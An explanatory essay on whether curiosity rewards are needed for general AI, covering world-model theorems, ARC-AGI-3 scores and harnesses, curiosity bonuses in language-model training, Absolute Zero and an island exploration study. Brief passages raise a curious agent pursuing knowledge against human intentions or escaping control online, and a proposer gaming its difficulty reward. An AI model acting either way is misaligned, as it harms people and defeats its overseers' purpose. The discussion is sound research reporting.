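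There is also only one known case of evolution producing general intelligence. Anyone who can ask whether this happens must live on a planet where it did. The case therefore shows that it can happen but gives little idea of how often it does.

A curious child may be a better precedent. Silver and colleagues suggest that evolution can explain the brain a baby is born with, while trial-and-error learning from an intrinsic reward can explain how it develops into an adult brain. That kind of learning is much closer to what a curious agent would do. But an agent that starts with a random network lacks the child's inherited brain and teachers.

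### Why a good world model isn't enough

The fourth premise is that learning about the world prepares an agent for new tasks. In its favour, a world model isn't tied to any one goal, just as one map can guide a traveller to any town on it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise connection between world models and general ability.

Their theorem assumes a world that the agent can observe fully, with a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and follows a fixed policy without random choices. Each goal it receives is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta = 0$ means optimal performance.

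If $P$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ whose error is limited:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent can bet that 100 pulls will open the door at most $k$ times, or that they will open it more than $k$ times. Its first move shows which bet it chose. If a good agent switches from one bet to the other at around $k = 70$, the door must open on about 70% of pulls. The agent's choices therefore contain this information, even if nobody designed the agent to have a world model.

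With $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the estimate is off by at most 7.5 percentage points. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the estimate is equally accurate if the agent can handle goals of 901 steps. Long-term competence therefore requires an accurate model, even in an agent that often fails. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only pursue immediate results. Richens and colleagues showed that such an agent can act perfectly with a policy that contains no information about these probabilities.

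The researchers also tested agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but they could still recover a fairly accurate model of the world from the agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to worlds that the agent can't fully observe.

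The theorem shows that a general agent has a world model. The argument from curiosity depends on the converse, that an agent with a good enough world model will be general. The converse doesn't follow, and chess is a counterexample. The rules specify exactly which position results from every move, so a beginner who has memorised them has a perfect world model of the game but still plays badly. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can have a world model and still fail because it plans poorly. In principle, an accurate model contains enough information to find a good policy for any well-defined goal, but finding that policy may take far too much computation.

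"General" in the theorem also has the limited meaning of handling many goals in one environment. A robot that could carry out any instruction in a single warehouse would qualify, even if it knew nothing about the street outside. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect.

Finally, a curious agent may learn the wrong things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. An agent that explores before it has a task doesn't know which ones matter. Schmidhuber accepts this problem for PowerPlay, writing that people can always design tasks for which the ones PowerPlay invents are no help, or even slow the search. He considers the benefits of curiosity in the real world obvious, but calls for theory and experiments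 to find out when they occur.

The experiments so far support only a modest version of the fourth premise. Curious agents have mostly transferred what they learned to related tasks in the same or very similar worlds. Clune reports a similar limit for *novelty search*, which selects robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. The robots learned ways of moving that also worked in new environments, but they didn't adapt to new tasks any faster.

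### Starting from nothing or from a trained model

The argument looks quite different depending on whether a curious agent starts from nothing in a rich world or researchers add a curiosity reward to a model already trained on a broad collection of human data.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) present evidence for training agents from scratch in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They trained agents to play Go on a small 9-by-9 board. An agent that learned only from winning and losing won every game against one that had learned to imitate the top 100 players. The researchers then trained the imitator with rewards too, but penalised it for moving away from its original style, as developers often do with language models. The agent trained from scratch won 66% of games against it when the penalty was weak and 92% when it was stronger. Human examples had apparently kept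 the imitator from exploring better strategies. Han and colleagues expect both agents to end up playing equally well if there is no penalty and training is unlimited.

However, this experiment rewarded winning, not curiosity. The reward was also easy to get, since even a game of Go between two random players ends with a winner. Rewards are much harder to get in language. With about 40,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) to choose from, there are around $10^{46}$ possible answers of just ten tokens, almost all of them gibberish. Han and colleagues consider it infeasible to learn language from rewards alone, and propose starting with artificial tasks that use far fewer tokens. A curiosity reward would give the agent something to learn from before its first correct answer, but it would also keep rewarding the agent for producing new gibberish.

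Hughes and colleagues prefer to start with a trained model, which can generate variations on what people already know and predict which ones people would find interesting. This makes the search much more efficient and steers it away from discoveries that are useless to people. They argue that exploration can in turn give the model the ability to keep producing new knowledge, which larger fixed datasets probably won't. Silver and colleagues similarly argue that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

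Adding curiosity to a trained model is the more practical option, but it doesn't support the original conclusion that curiosity makes a narrow system general. The model is already broad before it receives its first curiosity reward, so curiosity could at most extend its knowledge. Only an agent that starts from nothing, or from a single domain, can test that conclusion, and every premise of the argument is hardest to satisfy for such an agent.

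### Curiosity as one reward among several

A weaker view is that the reward of a general system would probably combine curiosity with rewards for whatever else the system is meant to achieve. This view avoids most of the difficulties above, because curiosity would not have to keep tracking new structure forever or produce transfer by itself. Many animals much simpler than humans seem to be curious, which suggests that curiosity was useful long before general intelligence appeared. Reinforcement learning researchers have also found it useful in games where rewards are rare.

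On this view, the agent may need the curiosity reward only early in training. A capable agent can seek information because it expects the information to be useful, just as a person may read a tedious tax guide without being interested in tax. AlphaZero receives no reward for protecting its queen in chess, but learns to do so because losing the queen usually means losing the game. An agent that understands its situation well enough can learn when to explore in the same way.

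Removing the reward at that point may be wise, because an agent that values new knowledge for its own sake might pursue it even when that harms people. Schmidhuber warned in 2011 that PowerPlay's curiosity could conflict with human intentions, and advised against letting a general version run uncontrolled on the internet. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) leaves open whether a system could become general without such a reward, since intrinsic motivation may be only one of many ways to make an agent explore.

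## How today's general systems explore unfamiliar environments

The large language models of 2026 are the broadest systems available for testing whether general ability requires a curiosity reward. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, they didn't need one. The companies keep their full training recipes secret, so a curiosity reward may play some part, but neither of the two main stages of training depends on one.

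In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each token in a vast collection of mostly human-written text from the tokens before it. If it gives the correct token a probability of $p$, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the loss is 1 bit when the probability is 1/2 and 10 bits when it is 1/1,024. A lower total loss means the text can be encoded in fewer bits, which makes pretraining a form of compression. The model doesn't explore during this stage, because people choose what it reads.

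The second stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. For example, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem and earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the rest. This reward is extrinsic, and it can be as rare as the one at the end of the corridor with 20 junctions. The method works because pretraining has already made success reasonably likely. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, about 7.7% of batches of eight attempts contain at least one success. At one success in a million attempts, the figure would be 0.0008%. Pretraining therefore helps the model reach its first reward, much as a curiosity bonus helps an agent that starts from nothing.

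### ARC-AGI-3

It is less obvious that such a model could explore a place it has never read about. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this directly. At each step, the agent gets a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells it the rules, the goal or which cells belong to the same object.

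The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people who were also new to the game. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. The baseline is demanding, since the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, according to an estimate from the official logs in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

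The benchmark has 25 public games, which anyone can practise on. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the benchmark's creators consider these an easier demonstration set. They reserve a semi-private set and a fully private set for claims about generalisation.

Results also depend on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and returns its actions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The table shows scores from ARC Prize's own testing, not those reported by developers.

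| Model (2026) | Official or standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March | 0.51% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, early July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, late July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

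The launch figure comes from Zeng and colleagues. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gives a different top score for that week, 0.37%, but both are under 1%. The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The later scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), which reports the results the foundation released on December 4. ARC Prize also lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with an adapter, but doesn't name the harness.

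### Memory mattered more than motivation

The gap between the two harnesses suggests that weak explorers may have lacked a memory of their earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move from a record of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

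The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But the two scores come from different sets of games, and Sol had scored higher on the public set even with the official harness. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, replied that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test.

The model explored better because it could remember what it had already found out, not because anyone had given it a new incentive to explore. Episodic memory may have helped Never Give Up in Craftax in a similar way.

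### Writing down the rules and testing them

The strong systems explore in a similar way. They write down what they think the rules are, act to test them, and revise them when a prediction fails. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that does this explicitly:

1. The agent writes its theory of the game as a Python program that predicts what each action will do.
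2. It runs the program against everything it has observed so far, and corrects any mismatch.
3. It rewrites the program to make it simpler, replacing special cases with general rules, and checks that the new version still fits the observations.
4. It plans inside the program, which costs no actions in the game, and then acts. The result becomes a new observation.

This is a world model that the agent writes as code instead of storing in a network's weights. The third step also resembles compression progress, except that the agent simplifies because it is instructed to, not because it earns a reward for saving bits.

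A program that fits every past observation can still be wrong about an action the agent has never tried. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* points out that an unknown game rarely comes with a complete test of whether a proposed model is right. So the agent has to choose its experiments well. Suppose eight rules are equally likely. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining rules, three actions are enough to find the right one, whereas testing the rules one at a time could take seven. An agent rewarded for information gain would choose the experiments that rule out half, and a language model can choose them because the answer is likely to help it finish the level.

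ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares how Opus 4.8 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, handled unfamiliar games. In one game, a blue object and an orange one move in mirror image. Opus 4.8 worked out the reflection by the fifth frame and cleared the level in 24 actions. Opus 4.7 took 136 actions of trial and error and never stated the rule. In another game, Opus 4.7 took 295 actions and restarted 17 times without working out which object it controlled.

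Later models needed less help from the harness to do this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and wrote its own equations for reflections. GPT-6 Astra wrote each game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track the state. With the standard harness, more thinking made Astra cheaper to run because it solved the games in fewer moves. It scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort.

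Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema around the same cycle of writing, testing and revising a program, and reported in July that it scored about 99% on the public games. That score is impressive for models that did far worse in ARC Prize's tests, but it overstates how well the method would do on new games. It is self-reported and comes from the easier set. The team ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, reran every game on which it scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5, and kept the better of the two scores.

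### Competition entries and the network that looked for change

ARC Prize's competition on the platform Kaggle is a stricter test because entries run on limited hardware without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on Kaggle's public leaderboard, which is separate from ARC Prize's 25 public games. The entry runs for nine hours on a single graphics card, using a compressed version of the open-source language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each agent tries short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

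Frieder trained no weights on the test games and used no learned exploration policy. One of the selected submissions did switch after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning, but the system learned about new games only by taking notes. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

StochasticGoose, an entry from the previous year, took nearly the opposite approach. Dries Smit developed it at the AI company Tufa Labs, using a small convolutional network and no language model. It learned during play which actions were likely to change the screen, and tried those more often. This is a simple relative of a control reward, because it favours actions that have an effect. It can save an agent from clicking on empty background thousands of times, but a change isn't necessarily progress, and an action that makes a light blink would look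 as promising as one that opens a door.

StochasticGoose won the preview competition in the summer of 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports that it scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels across three private games, while the runner-up scored 6.71% and completed 13. The preview was too small for these percentages to be compared with later ones. Still, seeking change was apparently the best method available when language models could barely play.

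Tufa Labs then started using language models too. Its next winning entry, The Duck, took the first milestone prize in June 2026. ARC Prize (2026) describes it as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running code. Faisal reports that the lab also won the full competition in December with a score of 72.56%. Nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

### Curiosity bonuses in language-model training

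Researchers still use curiosity-like rewards, now in the second stage of training, to address a familiar problem. As a model learns which answers earn rewards, it tends to settle on a few ways of solving problems and stop trying others.

Runpeng Dai, Linfeng Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for curiosity-driven exploration, add two bonuses to the reward for correct answers. The first depends on how unsure the model was of its own answer. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the model gave each one a probability of $p_t$, its *perplexity* is

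$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

An answer has a perplexity of 1.25 if every token had a probability of 0.8, and 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5. If two answers are correct, the less expected one receives a larger reward, so the model keeps using several methods. A wrong answer receives a smaller reward if the model gave it a higher probability. The second bonus rewards disagreement among several estimates of how well an unfinished answer will turn out, much as Plan2Explore rewards disagreement within an ensemble.

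These bonuses raised scores on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, by about 3 percentage points over the same training without them. On the 30 questions of one year's contest, that is roughly one more correct answer.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) gives the model a count-based bonus for final answers it has rarely produced for a problem. Counting whole solutions would fail because their text, like an Atari frame, almost never repeats exactly, but a mathematics problem usually produces only a limited number of different final answers. A second version penalises repeated answers within the same batch. Both versions improved accuracy and preserved more variety than training on correctness alone.

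The count depends only on the model's answer, so two quite different proofs with the same result count as one. Here too, counting requires choosing which states to treat as the same, and the form of the task makes it workable to group them by answer. The models that improved also had broad abilities before they received any bonus.

### Absolute Zero

A more ambitious approach lets the model invent its own training problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a single language model in two roles. As the *proposer*, it writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As the *solver*, it is given the program and must either predict the output from the input or find an input that produces the output, or it is given several examples of inputs and outputs and must write a program that fits them. The computer can check every answer, so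 nobody has to supply problems or solutions.

The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar{s}$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, the proposer receives a reward of 0.5 when four are correct and 0.875 when only one is. It receives nothing when all or none are correct. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver can only just solve.

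Training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, slightly above the best comparable models trained on problems that people had collected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on programs. Most curiosity experiments offer weaker evidence that a skill can carry over to a different kind of task.

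However, the proposer is rewarded for how difficult its problems are, whether or not the solver learns from them. If the solver had to guess a coin flip, it would be right about half the time, and the proposer would keep earning a reward of about 0.5. Zhao and colleagues exclude random programs by accepting only those that always give the same output for the same input. But a program that thoroughly scrambles its input and outputs a single 0 or 1 would pass this check, and its output could look just as random to the solver. The reward also doesn't distinguish useful problems from convoluted ones. The model was first pretrained on human text and code, so "zero" refers only to the problems in the second stage of training.

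### Thirty hours on an island

Games and mathematics problems both give the model a goal. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) asked what a language model does when it has no task. The MIT team placed each of 13 copies of an agent called Eko, built on Claude Opus 4.7, alone on a simulated island for 30 hours. The island had hills, and the agent could carry, stack or throw twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received the position and shape of every object as text.

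Every hour the island returned to its original state and the agent lost its conversation history. Only its files survived, including a diary and a list of things it had learned. The model's weights never changed, and the agent received no reward of any kind during the run.

The agents climbed, built towers, played versions of basketball and bowling, and ran experiments. One agent tested whether a block thrown during a jump inherits the jump's speed. It compared throws from the air and from the ground at the same settings, then tested the prediction that a throw made while falling would go less far, which was correct. Six agents discovered this technique, which the researchers who built the island hadn't known was possible.

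Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour on each of four tasks, and compared it with fresh agents that had no notes:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest rock | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto that rock from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
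| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, so building more depends on knowing that a hard impact of the rock creates new cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores didn't change. When they deleted the jump-throw from another agent's notes, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the rock instead of 60 seconds. These results are strong evidence that the agents' skills were stored in their notes.

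Notes can also preserve mistakes. One agent had noted that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted that note. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform. It spent 25 sessions in a row laying out pictures on the ground, choosing each one because it wasn't on its list of finished pictures. Each picture was new, such as a sailboat after a butterfly, but making it taught the agent little about the island. A reward for learning progress would probably have led it to try something else.

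The study is weaker evidence for curiosity than the results suggest. A file in each agent's workspace described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The researchers tracked how varied the activities were in five further runs without this file, but the 13 agents in the later tests all had it. The study also compared 30 hours of free exploration with none, so it doesn't show that play taught the agents more than 30 hours of assigned practice would have. According to Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026), the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu of UC Berkeley was impressed, but thought there was still too little evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour.

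### Unnecessary or inherited

These results could mean that curiosity rewards were unnecessary, because a system that can reason about what it doesn't know can explore without them. Random network distillation took nearly two billion frames to learn Montezuma's Revenge, while Opus 4.8 cleared a level of another game in 24 actions. The games are very different, but no difference between them explains a gap of that size. Much of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 came from better memory and reasoning, and no curiosity reward appears in the accounts of the leading entries.

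On the other reading, the models rely on the products of human curiosity. Their training text includes laboratory notes, bug reports, travel writing and video game guides, which record what curious people discovered and how they went about it. An agent that lists its hypotheses, changes one thing at a time and writes down the result follows a method that people took centuries to develop. Even Eko's instruction to be curious works only because the model was trained on descriptions of how curious people behave.

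The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik has long argued for something like the second reading. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) presents her view through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. In the stone soup folk tale, travellers promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers end up supplying the vegetables. Gopnik has used the tale before to point out how much people contribute to AI, including the text it learns from and the ratings that refine it.

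She set out the argument more fully with Yiu and Eliza Kosoy in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They describe language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know. Children also imitate, but they discover new things by acting on the world. In one test, people and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is the more obvious drawing tool, but a teapot with a round base works. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and the language models of the time did worse.

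Research on play supports her account of children. In a 2007 experiment by Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz, an adult showed preschoolers a box with two levers. If the adult pressed both levers together, so that the children couldn't tell what each one did, they tended to keep playing with that box even when they could have a new one. If they had seen each lever work separately, they preferred the new box. A reward for novelty would favour the new box in both cases, while a reward for information gain would explain why the children's preference depended on what they had seen.

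Recent results count against Gopnik's claims about what models can't do. In 2026, models work out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting, often with fewer actions than people need, and Eko found a technique its designers didn't know about. But her point about where the ability came from still stands, because all of these models learned from human text, whereas children are curious long before they can read.

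The two readings are compatible, because a curiosity reward may be necessary only for systems that can't learn from the records of curious people. The readings lead to different predictions only for tasks that those records don't cover. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test such tasks, since people designed its games and can solve them. Levent Alpöge's 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude went beyond anything people had managed, but a person had posed the problem in 1859. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is designing its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, around tasks that require new ideas. A more direct experiment would be to pretrain a model on text that contains no accounts of experiments or exploration, then see how well it plays the games.
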